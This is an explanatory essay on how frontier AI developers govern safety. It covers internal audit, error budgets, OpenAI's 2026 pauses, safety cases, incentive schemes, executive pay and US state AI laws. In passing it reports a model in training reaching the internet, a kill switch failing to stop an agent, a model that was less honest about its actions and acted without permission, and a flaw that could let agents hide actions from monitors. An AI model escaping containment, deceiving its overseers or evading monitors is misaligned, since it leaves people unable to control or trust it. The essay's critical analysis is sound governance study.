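In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett argues that auditors should be independent of senior management and report directly to the board. Otherwise the board learns about risk only from the executives it is supposed to oversee. He also suggests internal audit as a contact point for whistleblowers.

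The model can easily exist on paper without changing anything. In 2013, after the financial crisis, a UK parliamentary commission found that the model had given banks a "wholly misplaced sense of security". Responsibilities had blurred, and staff in risk and audit lacked the status to challenge the people making the money. An analyst at an AI developer would face the same problem if the head of a popular product could ignore her. Microsoft's central risk register helps only if someone can act on the risks it lists.

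OpenAI has moved its first two lines of defense closer together. In July 2026 it put its safety teams under a new vice president responsible for both research and safety, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said this would give safety work an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches. He may be right, since people who work next to a training team hear about its problems sooner. But their boss is now also responsible for research progress, so someone else needs to validate their figures. OpenAI says its Safety Advisory Group "may" review decisions about whether protections are sufficient, with oversight from a board committee, but that wording doesn't guarantee a review.

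The four outside firms now working inside OpenAI could do some of what an internal auditor does. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi describes the terms for one of them, Apollo Research, which is sending six people for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but can't ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. An internal auditor could report the same conversation directly to the board. thezvi welcomes the arrangement but thinks it falls short of Sam Altman's pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

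All of these checks depend on staff being willing to report bad news. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, who then warned in an open letter that the dismissals could discourage others from speaking up. OpenAI says they broke its rules on sensitive information and were not dismissed for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but an internal auditor with access to the investigation could at least give the board an independent opinion.

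### Error budgets

Google's site reliability engineers, who keep its services running, have a simple way to connect a missed target to a consequence. They start from the idea that 100% availability is the wrong goal for almost any service, because users barely notice the last fraction of a percent and it is very expensive to achieve. The gap between the target and 100% becomes an *error budget*, which the product team can use up. A service with a target of 99.9% over 30 days has a budget of:

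30 × 24 × 60 × 0.1% = 43.2 minutes of failure

While budget remains, the team can release new features as fast as it likes. Once the failures add up to more than 43.2 minutes, feature releases stop until the service is back within its target. Urgent repairs and security fixes can continue. Developers who want to release and engineers who want stability don't have to argue about when to stop, because both sides agreed to the figure in advance and a monitoring system tracks the failures.

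This works well for safety failures that are frequent and recoverable. Suppose the chat app handles a million requests a day and its filter has to run on 99.9% of them. The 30-day budget is 30,000 unfiltered requests. If a faulty update causes 24,000 requests to skip the filter one evening, the team has used 80% of its budget and will be careful with the next update.

An error budget fails for rare, irreversible harm. The hypothetical company tolerates 0.02 successful attacks a year, so a single attack would use up fifty years of budget, and stopping feature releases afterwards wouldn't help the victims. An unused budget is also weak evidence that the risk is within tolerance. If the real risk were ten times the tolerance, the company would still have an 82% chance of no attacks in one year and a 37% chance of none in five. Google also encourages its teams to use what is left of their budget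 for faster releases and experiments, but an AI developer shouldn't weaken a filter because there have been no attacks so far that year.

A developer can get around part of this by budgeting for warning signs instead of disasters. For example, it might allow three cases a quarter in which only the last barrier keeps a model in its sandbox, and stop new training jobs if there are more. The developer has to count failed attempts, or it would use none of the budget until a model escaped. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi wants developers to treat any attempt as an incident, even if a control prevents it or the model gives up.

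David Robinson, the former OpenAI employee, objects to the approach of learning from failures. He wrote that releasing systems and then fixing them "guarantees periodic failures", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*. OpenAI drew the opposite lesson from an internal trial of a model built for long tasks. The model failed in ways that existing tests had missed, so the company paused access, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access. OpenAI presents this as evidence for gradual deployment in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). That is reasonable for a small trial with employees, but Robinson's objection is much stronger when a failure reaches another company's systems, as happened that same month.

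### Five responses to a miss

Suppose the testers try 3,000 new attacks on the coding agent in September and 24 succeed. At that 0.8% success rate, the expected number of successful attacks is about 0.019 a year, more than twice the allowance of 0.008. Leadership could respond in several ways.

| Response | Expected attacks a year from this product | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Add engineers | 0.019 until they finish | Other projects lose staff |
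| Move the date to 31 December | 0.019 until then | Customers' victims bear the extra risk |
| Weaken the target | 0.019 with no end date | The company's total rises to about 0.031, above its tolerance of 0.02 |
| Restrict the release to customers whose identity it has checked | 0.005, if this removes three-quarters of the attacks | Some honest customers lose access |
| Halt the product | None | Everyone loses access, and attackers may move to the chat app |

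Restricting or halting the product reduces the risk immediately, unlike adding engineers, moving the date or weakening the target. It makes sense here to restrict the product at once, add engineers, and lift the restriction when the team passes the test. A halt makes more sense if the company doesn't understand why the attacks succeeded, because then it can't tell which customers to restrict.

Changing a date or a target is sometimes reasonable. Anthropic moved the date of its security trial before the deadline had passed and gave its reasons. A company may also learn that the original figure was based on a bad estimate. But the people who missed the target shouldn't be the ones to decide that it was too strict.

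### What to settle before the result

Suppose instead that nine attacks get through. The team has failed the test it agreed to, because its plan allowed only four misses. The plan set that limit because a test of 3,000 attacks can't measure the true rate exactly. With nine misses, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is about 0.52%, which would mean 0.013 attacks a year. A busy executive could still easily accept the team's argument that it stopped 99.7% of the attacks, which is better than 99.67%.

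To prevent this, the company should write down several things before anyone sees a result:

- the counting rule, the pass mark, the date and the number of attempts the team gets
- who grades the result, which shouldn't be the team
- what happens automatically after a miss, and who can overrule it
- what evidence would lift a restriction or end a halt
- who can change the target, and how the record will show it

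When a target is changed, the simplest rule is to apply the new one only to future tests. A result that missed the old target stays in the record as a miss, even if everyone later agrees that the old target was wrong. The record should also distinguish "completed", "partly completed", "missed" and "dropped", so that a team with a mixed result isn't tempted to report it as completed.

The company also has to test its means of halting, because a plan to halt at a certain threshold is worth little if the halt doesn't work. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that, in one incident Robinson cited, a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent.

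### What set off OpenAI's decisions in 2026

OpenAI slowed or stopped its work several times in 2026, which makes it the best public case of what an AI developer does when its safety falls short. Its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, had a preset "Critical" threshold for hacking. A model reaches it if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from a general instruction.

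| Decision | What set it off | Was there a published threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| July: pause runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access | The Hugging Face incident | No |
| 7 August: slow work on the Astra model | Tests that couldn't rule out the Critical level | Yes |
| August: pause some RL training for two weeks | Mainly the Hugging Face incident | No |
| September: stop training and evaluating the most capable models for 11 days | A model in training reached the internet | No |
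| September: shelve GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal tests | No pass mark |

OpenAI's decision on 7 August is the clearest example of a company acting on a preset threshold. It had only preliminary results and said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. Its framework required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards, and it did so, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, it confirmed that Astra had reached that level. Acting before the result was certain gave it more than three extra weeks to prepare.

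The two-week pause is harder to classify. OpenAI cited both the incident and the early evidence about Astra in its 18 August announcement, and told reporters that its measures were not simply a reaction to the breach, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports. But OpenAI also wrote that it paused the training "after the recent Hugging Face incident" to act on an existing commitment to slow down or stop whenever a risk became unacceptable. The commitment didn't specify a measurement for determining when a risk had become unacceptable, so the incident is the more convincing trigger.

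The pause covered only RL on the newest models meant for release, and OpenAI said it did not apply to all research, training or products. The company separately held back its largest planned RL run while it used smaller runs to check the models' behaviour and its safeguards. It restarted that run on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI described the kinds of evidence it wanted before resuming, but did not say how much would be enough.

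OpenAI then restricted Astra's release, giving its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers first, with wider access for defenders to follow. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests, a big improvement on 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Refusals are only one of several layers of protection. But OpenAI stated no target for the refusal rate, so outsiders can't tell whether 91.5% was high enough to meet one.

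The September pause began after a model in training reached the internet, even though OpenAI had spent August strengthening its research environments. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. OpenAI used teams of AI agents to look for ways out, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed on 1 October. In a statement quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, the company said it had found no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors detecting it.

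Attacking the new defences was a much better test than reviewing them on paper, but the company's wording still allows for a route that takes effort or that monitors would notice. OpenAI may have applied a stricter standard internally, but confidence is a poor condition for resuming because the company judges its own confidence and wants to resume. In late October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

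OpenAI stopped GPT-6.1 Astra before release because of test results. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal, as quoted by thezvi, that the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had done, and that it more often went ahead without permission or used outside tools when that might be unsafe. Altman called the decision normal practice for a model that wouldn't have been good for users. OpenAI plans to reuse the base model for further training.

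Like the European rail scheme, a comparison with GPT-6 Astra detects a decline but sets no absolute limit. OpenAI has not published a maximum rate of deception that would block a release.

Based on the published record, incidents triggered more of these decisions than preset thresholds did. This supports Robinson's description of OpenAI's safety work as reactive. But the company may have had thresholds it didn't publish, and it twice acted on test results before any release had gone wrong.

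### How a safety case differs from a target

On 28 September, the day news of the shelved model broke, OpenAI proposed its safety documentation for frontier RL runs. A target sets a result to reach, and a safety case has to explain why reaching it would make the system safe enough in the context where people will use it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) includes this condition in its definition of a safety case.

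The coding agent's target is to stop 99.67% of attacks. In a safety case, the team would claim that the product will cause no more than 0.008 successful attacks a year. It would have to defend every step behind that claim, including why there would be 2.4 attacks a year without safeguards, whether the test attacks resemble real ones, and whether the filter and the monitor could fail together. If the number of attackers doubles, the team can still meet its target, but its safety case would no longer hold. Conversely, a product that misses its target might have a good safety case if only twenty trusted customers can use it.

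A safety case still needs a risk tolerance. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk, so someone has to decide what risk is unacceptable.

OpenAI's proposal covers RL training but not the model's later use, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Developers would document the model's alignment, the environment that contains it and the monitoring. They would track whether the model recognises when it is being tested, with thresholds that block further progress, and would keep unalterable records of agents' activity. Staff would also record their dissent by imagining in advance how the training run could go wrong.

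Several senior people, including the research lead or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review the case, and each could veto the run. A veto is a stronger check than a majority vote, but the head of safety would need courage to use it if they report to the person who wants the run to continue. thezvi would also like the board and ordinary technical staff to have vetoes. He considers the list far better than current practice, but he doubts that completing all of it would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI, partly because a list can leave out the risk that matters.

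Older industries have also learned that people can write a safety case to justify a decision they have already made. In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and found that the people who wrote it had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. An AI developer could reduce this danger by paying someone outside the training team to argue that the training run should stop.

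By 18 November, OpenAI listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced and said they were slowing its releases.

OpenAI's leaders have since proposed preset capability limits for the whole industry. Under the plan, reported on 1 December in InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), companies would have to show that they have adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass a limit. The requirements at the first limit would focus on whether people can still monitor the models. OpenAI suggests setting the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that developers' perplexity figures are hard to compare and that perplexity doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more dangerous without reaching the next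 limit, unless the other tests in the plan detect the change.

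## How pay, promotion and resources affect safety targets

An *internal incentive* is a reward, penalty or allocation of resources that a company attaches to a target. The head of the coding agent product has a safety test to pass in September. She probably also has a launch date to meet, and her bonus and next promotion may depend on it. If the incentives for the launch are much stronger than those for safety, she has a reason to move engineers off the safety work, regardless of her plan.

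### When one task is easier to measure than another

In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed jobs with several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. In their *multitask* model, a strong reward for the easily measured task draws effort away from the rest. They give the example that if teachers' pay depends on pupils' test scores, teachers may neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

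Suppose the company offers the head of the coding agent $60,000 for launching a new version by 1 October and another $60,000 for safety. She has four engineers on safeguards. Moving two of them to the launch would raise her chance of launching on time from 50% to 90%, but it would lower the share of attacks the safeguards stop from 99.92% to 99.5%.

Her best choice depends on how the company judges safety. If it uses the test in her plan, which allows at most four misses in 3,000 new attacks, moving the engineers cuts her chance of passing from 90% to about 0.1%. If a senior manager instead rates the team's general commitment to safety, her chance of a good rating might fall only from 90% to 80%.

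| | Keeps all four on safeguards | Moves two to the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks a year (allowance 0.008) | 0.002 | 0.012 |
| Expected bonus if the company uses the test | $84,000 | $54,000 |
| Expected bonus if a manager gives a rating | $84,000 | $102,000 |

With the rating, she gains $18,000 on average by weakening the safeguards. To remove that incentive, the company would have to raise the safety bonus above $240,000 or cut the launch bonus below $15,000. Cutting the launch bonus is probably better, because a very large bonus for a vague rating would mostly encourage her to impress the senior manager.

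Holmström and Milgrom reach the same conclusion more generally. In the simplest version of their model, the company measures release work exactly and safety work not at all. The best reward for an extra week of release work is then:

reward = *V* − *d* × *S*

Here *V* is the value to the company of a week of release work, *S* is the value of a week of safety work, and *d* is how many weeks of safety work each week of release work displaces. If *V* is $10,000, *S* is $15,000 and *d* is 0.5, the reward should be $2,500, a quarter of what the release work is worth. If *d* is 0.8, the result is negative, so any launch bonus does harm.

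The model assumes that people do some safety work without a bonus, out of pride or because they care about the result. A plain salary doesn't weaken that motive. The model also gives a reason to divide jobs by how measurable they are, so that someone who earns a bonus for launching a product isn't in charge of the engineers who work on safeguards. But those engineers may then learn about product changes too late.

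### What Microsoft pays its chief executive for

Among AI developers, Microsoft has published the most detailed account of how security affects its leaders' pay. As a listed company, it has to describe executive pay in a proxy statement, the document that shareholders receive before their annual vote. Microsoft's *Notice of Annual Shareholders Meeting and Proxy Statement 2025* (2025) covers fiscal 2025 (July 2024 to June 2025). The table shows what the chief executive, Satya Nadella, would have received for hitting every target exactly.

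| Part of target pay | Amount | What it depended on |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | $2.5 million | Fixed |
| Cash incentive, financial (70%) | $5.25 million | Revenue and operating income |
| Cash incentive, security (10%) | $0.75 million | The board's assessment |
| Cash incentive, products, customers and stakeholders (10%) | $0.75 million | The board's assessment |
| Cash incentive, culture (10%) | $0.75 million | The board's assessment |
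| Performance stock | $50 million | Revenue growth in four areas, adjusted for shareholder return |

Security therefore accounted for $0.75 million of $60 million, or 1.25%. For Microsoft's other top executives, the operational categories made up half of the cash incentive. If security was a third of that half, it came to about 1.8% of finance chief Amy Hood's target pay.

That year, Microsoft used security as a measure for executive pay for the first time, GeekWire reported. Financial results already had a 70% weight in fiscal 2024, according to Microsoft's *Notice of Annual Shareholders Meeting and Proxy Statement 2024* (2024). That share stayed the same because Microsoft made room for security by merging two other operational categories.

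The board can score each operational category from 0 to 200%, so the difference between the worst and best possible security scores is worth $1.5 million. Shareholder return affects pay far more. If Microsoft's three-year return rises from the 60th to the 70th percentile of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, the stock award grows by a quarter, which is worth $12.5 million when revenue growth is on target.

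The financial goals are also more precise than the security goals. Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, had a revenue growth target of 36.76% for fiscal 2025. Actual growth was 34.58%, which a set scale converted into a payout of 85.52% for that measure. For security, the board gave Nadella 140%. Its published reasons include the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers working on the Secure Future Initiative, progress in all six of the programme's areas, and cybersecurity help for more than 700 rural hospitals. These mostly measure effort. The board cited no count of break-ins and no required level of protection.

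This resembles the multitask model, because the rewards for growth are very large and exactly measured, while the reward for security is small and depends on a general judgement. Raising the security weight to 20% or 30% wouldn't solve the problem while the security score remains a judgement. Microsoft could instead base part of the score on figures it already collects, such as the share of serious vulnerabilities it fixes on time.

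Microsoft's record gives little support to the argument that the stock award already rewards security because a bad breach would drive customers away and lower the share price. The fiscal 2023 award covered July 2022 to June 2025, a period that includes both break-ins that prompted the Secure Future Initiative. Microsoft's shareholder return was at the 80th percentile of the S&P 500, and the award paid out 161.52% of its target.

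After the cyber attacks, Nadella asked for a smaller cash incentive for fiscal 2024 (Pringle, 2024). He received $5.2 million instead of $10.66 million. This voluntary cut was more than three times the largest difference the new security score could make to his pay. His total pay still rose by more than 60% that year because of his stock.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, received $90.6 million in fiscal 2026, including a cash bonus of $10.3 million, according to Rediff's *How Much Is Satya Nadella Paid?*, which cites the Seattle Times. His total pay was about $6 million less than the year before, which Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft says Stripe’s Collison brings ‘deep expertise in technology’*, attributes to weaker Xbox revenue. Under the fiscal 2025 weights, growth in Xbox content and services accounted for 15% of the stock award, or $7.5 million at target, which was ten times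 the amount tied to security.

### Reviews and promotion

Companies can use performance reviews to give most employees, who have no stock award of that size, a reason to work on safety. In August 2024, Microsoft made security a "core priority" for every employee. Staff have to discuss with their managers what they did for security. In internal documents obtained by The Verge, Microsoft warned that neglecting security could affect promotions, pay rises and bonuses, and told employees to choose security when it conflicts with another priority.

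The rule gives an engineer some protection if she delays a feature to fix a flaw, but how much depends on her manager, whose own review also covers the feature. The rule can also turn into paperwork, because someone who writes "completed the security training" has technically answered the question. Managers could ask for something they can check, such as an old system the employee shut down or a flaw she reported.

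Promotion is harder to change because successful safety work, such as preventing a break-in, often leaves nothing to show, unlike a product launch. Michael Lynch, a former Google engineer, described a similar problem with maintenance work in a 2018 essay. He had spent much of his time fixing bugs and adding tests to an old data system, and a promotion committee that had never met him turned him down because it couldn't see enough impact. He then began choosing work by how it would look to the next committee. This is one account from before the current AI boom, but the committee rewarded the work it could see, as the multitask model predicts.

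The baselines in local plans can make some of this work visible. For example, an engineer can show a committee that they raised a filter's success rate from 98.8% to 99.9%. For work with no such measure, the committee could ask the risk owner or the people who rely on the control how much the work helped.

### What other developers disclose

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta don't appear to have published a comparable weight for AI safety in executive pay. In 2022, Google's parent, Alphabet, granted its chief executive performance stock that depended on shareholder return relative to other large companies. Meta pays Mark Zuckerberg a salary of one dollar and no bonus, so his financial incentive comes from the value of his shares.

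Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic commonly hold equity too, which gains value as the company grows. Holding equity could make them careful, since a catastrophe could destroy the company, but as owners they can lose only the value of their shares, however great the harm to other people. Karnofsky said that Anthropic's staff could get poor performance reviews for missing roadmap goals, which suggests that managers take those goals into account, but Anthropic hasn't said how much the goals count.

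### Computing power and staff

Computing power can matter more to a research team than a bonus, since the team can't run its experiments without it. An AI developer never has enough for everyone, so managers learn from each allocation what leadership will support when two projects conflict.

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team to work out within four years how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. In May 2024, the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had at times struggled to get computing power. OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved its work to other groups.

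Later that month, about half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune that the team had never come close to receiving 20% and that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down its requests. One said that nobody had told the team whether the pledge meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little at first and most of it in the last year.

That ambiguity makes the pledge hard to grade. OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after making the pledge, and until then it could in theory still have delivered most of the computing power later. The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it applied only to the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's total later grew fivefold, 20% of the old amount would be 4% of the new one. Spread evenly over four years, that would be 1% of the new total each year.

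A team could hold leadership to such a pledge more easily if it specified:

- the total from which the company calculates the share, and whether that total grows
- the amount due each quarter
- the type of chips, since old ones may be useless for research on new models
- what happens when a product launch needs the same chips
- who publishes the amount that the team actually received

Safety work that runs on other teams' models, such as OpenAI's new monitoring, needs extra computing power. If this comes out of a research team's own allocation, every exemption leaves the team with more computing power for experiments. If the company sets the amount aside before dividing up the rest, the team gains no computing power from an exemption.

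Leadership can allocate people in the same way. In 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Such a transfer affects priorities at once, because the engineers' former managers can't use them for a launch. The number still measures effort, and it includes reliability work, which is largely about keeping a service running. Judging the transfer's effect on safety would require knowing how many of the 150 went to security, how long they stayed and which controls they finished.

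### Do safety bonuses make people hide injuries?

Industrial companies have paid workers and managers for low injury rates for decades. A crew might share a prize for a month without a recorded injury. This gives every member a reason to be careful and a reason not to report a sprained wrist, and the recorded injury rate is the same whether an injury was avoided or unreported.

Under-reporting is common. In 1999, Glenn Pransky and colleagues studied 98 workers at an industrial site whose managers wanted to reach zero reported injuries. Fewer than 5% had officially reported a work-related injury or illness in the past year, but over 85% had work-related symptoms, and 30% had lost time or needed lighter duties. Some feared reprisals, and others thought pain was a normal part of the job.

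In 2008, Tahira Probst and colleagues compared the injury logs of 38 construction contractors with medical claims. Contractors whose workers described a poor attitude to safety had left 81% of recordable injuries out of their logs, compared with 47% where workers described a good one. Even an AI developer with a good safety culture therefore shouldn't assume that it hears about most of its incidents.

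It is less clear that bonuses discourage workers from reporting injuries. In 2012, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, estimated that about a fifth of American manufacturers rewarded workers for low injury rates. Experts told the GAO that such schemes could discourage reporting, but it found only two studies that had tested this, and neither found a relationship. The danger seems plausible, but the size of the effect is unknown, because companies with bonuses may differ in other ways from companies without them, and hidden injuries are hard to count.

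An executive bonus scheme can go wrong even if every figure is accurate. In April 2010, the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico and killed 11 people, nine of whom worked for its owner, Transocean. The company's executives still received safety bonuses for 2010 because its overall rate of recorded incidents had improved. That rate mostly counted small accidents, as BP's indicator had, but Transocean also used it to set pay. The company called 2010 its best year for safety. After a public outcry, the executives gave the bonuses to a fund for the victims' families.

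Broader research on executive pay gives mixed results. Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita (2022) examined how S&P 100 companies linked pay to environmental and social goals, including safety. They found that most companies that disclosed a weight based only about 1.5% to 3% of the chief executive's pay on such goals, and that outsiders usually couldn't check the results. Microsoft's 1.25% for security is therefore not unusually low. Caroline Flammer, Bryan Hong and Dylan Minor (2019) found that companies adopting such criteria later reduced their emissions, which suggests that the criteria can have an effect. But companies often adopt them when they already intend to improve, so the criteria may not have caused the reductions.

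Pressure to meet financial targets can make work more dangerous. Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel (2017) found higher injury rates at American companies that had just met or narrowly beaten analysts' profit forecasts than at others. They also found signs that managers had increased workloads and cut spending to reach those forecasts. A developer that reviews only its safety bonuses could miss a stronger opposing incentive elsewhere in its pay scheme.

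### The dispute over "Goals Gone Wild"

A specific goal can lead people to neglect other things or misreport their results, even when no money depends on it. *Goals Gone Wild* (Ordóñez, Schweitzer, Galinsky and Bazerman, 2009) makes this argument and proposes that goals carry a warning label, as medicines do. One of its examples is the Ford Pinto. Ford set out to build a car that weighed under 2,000 pounds and cost under $2,000, on a very short schedule. Its managers met the goal but left the car with a fuel tank that could catch fire in a rear-end collision.

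In a 2004 experiment, Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Bambi Douma asked people to make words from sets of letters and check their own work. Some had a goal of nine words per round, and others only had to do their best. Those with a goal were more likely to claim words they hadn't made, particularly when they had fallen just short, and this happened even when meeting the goal earned them no money.

Edwin Locke and Gary Latham, who developed much of goal-setting theory, replied the same year, accusing the critics of abandoning good scholarship. They argued that cases like the Pinto are anecdotes that other causes could explain, and that hundreds of studies show that specific, difficult goals improve performance. They also said that researchers already knew the pitfalls and how to avoid them, for instance by also setting goals for quality or ethics.

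The two sides disagree less about the facts than their titles suggest. Locke and Latham's evidence shows that goals increase effort on whatever they measure, while Ordóñez and colleagues mostly worry about what goals leave out. For an AI developer, the greater concern is a precise launch date combined with a vague safety goal, as at Ford. Removing the date is rarely realistic, but leadership can make the safety goal just as specific.

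### Pay schemes that reduce misreporting

An all-or-nothing bonus gives people the strongest reason to distort a result that narrowly misses the target. In the example, a fifth successful attack in September would cost the head of the coding agent $60,000, so she has a strong reason to argue that one of the five shouldn't count. If the bonus instead fell by $4,000 with each successful attack, the fifth would cost her $4,000. The pass mark for releasing the product could still be four successful attacks. Locke himself has warned that all-or-nothing bonuses can tempt people to cheat.

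Making the launch bonus conditional on safety works only if the safety measure is good. Suppose the head of the coding agent gets nothing for the launch unless she also earns the safety bonus. If the test decides the safety bonus, moving two engineers would reduce her expected total from $81,000 to about $100. If the manager's rating decides it, the same move would raise the total to $91,200, so she would still move them.

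Independent measurement makes misreporting harder. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this with pollution audits in Gujarat, India, in an experiment published in 2013. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported readings just below the legal limit. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories began to pollute less. Inside an AI developer, the equivalent would be a tester whose assignment, pay and promotion don't depend on the product team.

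A company can also reward people for reporting problems. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American aviation, and the FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. An AI developer could promise the same to an engineer who accidentally gives a model internet access and reports it. It could also pay for useful reports, though paying for each one would encourage people to split one problem into several reports.

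Some failures appear only after the yearly bonus has been paid. A filter that passes its tests in September may turn out a year later to have missed a whole class of attacks. The company could hold back part of a manager's bonus for two or three years and cancel that part if investigators find that the manager hid a known weakness. It shouldn't cancel it just because someone discovered a weakness, since managers would then have a reason to hope that nobody looks for one.

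## How legal and other external requirements differ from internal targets

The head of the coding agent product may lose a bonus if her team misses its target, but the company can change the bonus, the target or the test whenever it likes. It can't change an *external mandate*, which is a requirement set by a law, regulator or binding code outside the company. However, the new laws on advanced AI mostly require companies to follow safety policies that they write themselves, which makes the difference smaller.

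### Three kinds of rule

Coglianese and Lazer's *Management-Based Regulation* (2003) sorts rules by the stage of a company's work at which they intervene. The examples here are hypothetical.

| Kind of rule | What it prescribes | Example for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Technology-based | A method | Nobody may copy a model's weights without a second person's approval |
| Performance-based | A result | A model may cause at most 0.02 successful attacks a year |
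| Management-based | Planning | The developer must work out how someone could misuse its model, write a plan to prevent it and follow the plan |

Rules about methods work best when companies resemble each other and their technology changes slowly, so that one solution suits them all. Rules about results let each company find its cheapest solution, but they require a regulator who can measure the results at a reasonable cost. When neither kind of rule is practical, Coglianese and Lazer see a strong case for rules about planning, because companies know more about their own hazards than any inspector does.

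Frontier AI fits that description fairly well, because developers' systems differ and change every few months, and the worst harms are too rare to measure by counting them. All the AI rules discussed below mainly require planning. Some provisions prescribe a method, such as reporting an incident within 72 hours, but none of the rules sets a maximum level of harm.

A regulator can also combine the three. The US Department of Agriculture requires meat plants to plan for contamination and also limits the amount of *Salmonella* that inspectors may find in the product.

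### What three American states require

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December and an amended version in March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as sharing one core template.

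Their main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with over 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Such a developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The California law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists ten topics for the framework. They include the thresholds the developer uses to recognise dangerous capabilities, its protections, the security of unreleased weights, the risks of using models inside the company, and the "internal governance practices" that ensure the developer carries out these measures.

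A developer could cover all ten topics without stating a numerical target, naming a risk owner or saying how many engineers will do the work. It can also loosen its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The laws therefore give legal force to a company's own targets only if the company puts them in its framework.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
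|---|---|---|---|
| Framework required from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| What it must describe | How the developer "approaches" ten topics | "In detail", how it "handles" the same ten | As in California |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Summaries of risks from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer specifies | Every three months, or on another schedule the state agrees to | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, with some say for the state |
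| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As in New York |

The New York wording comes from the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The phrase "in detail" could matter a good deal, because a regulator could object to a framework that promises "appropriate safeguards" without describing any.

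SB 53's reporting rules have a large gap. Unauthorised access to a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a thief copied the hypothetical developer's weights, the company might have nothing to report under this heading until somebody got hurt. An analysis for the California Legislature lists this kind of narrowing, to incidents that cause harm, among the bill's amendments. The narrowing leaves the state with mostly lagging indicators. One category does cover warning signs. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

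California and Illinois also require companies to let employees who work on the most serious risks report a danger anonymously. The company must update these employees every month on its investigation. Directors and officers must see the reports and the company's responses at least once a quarter, unless a report accuses them. This gives the board some information that doesn't depend on the chief executive's view. California's lawmakers removed contractors from the protections.

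### The Illinois audit

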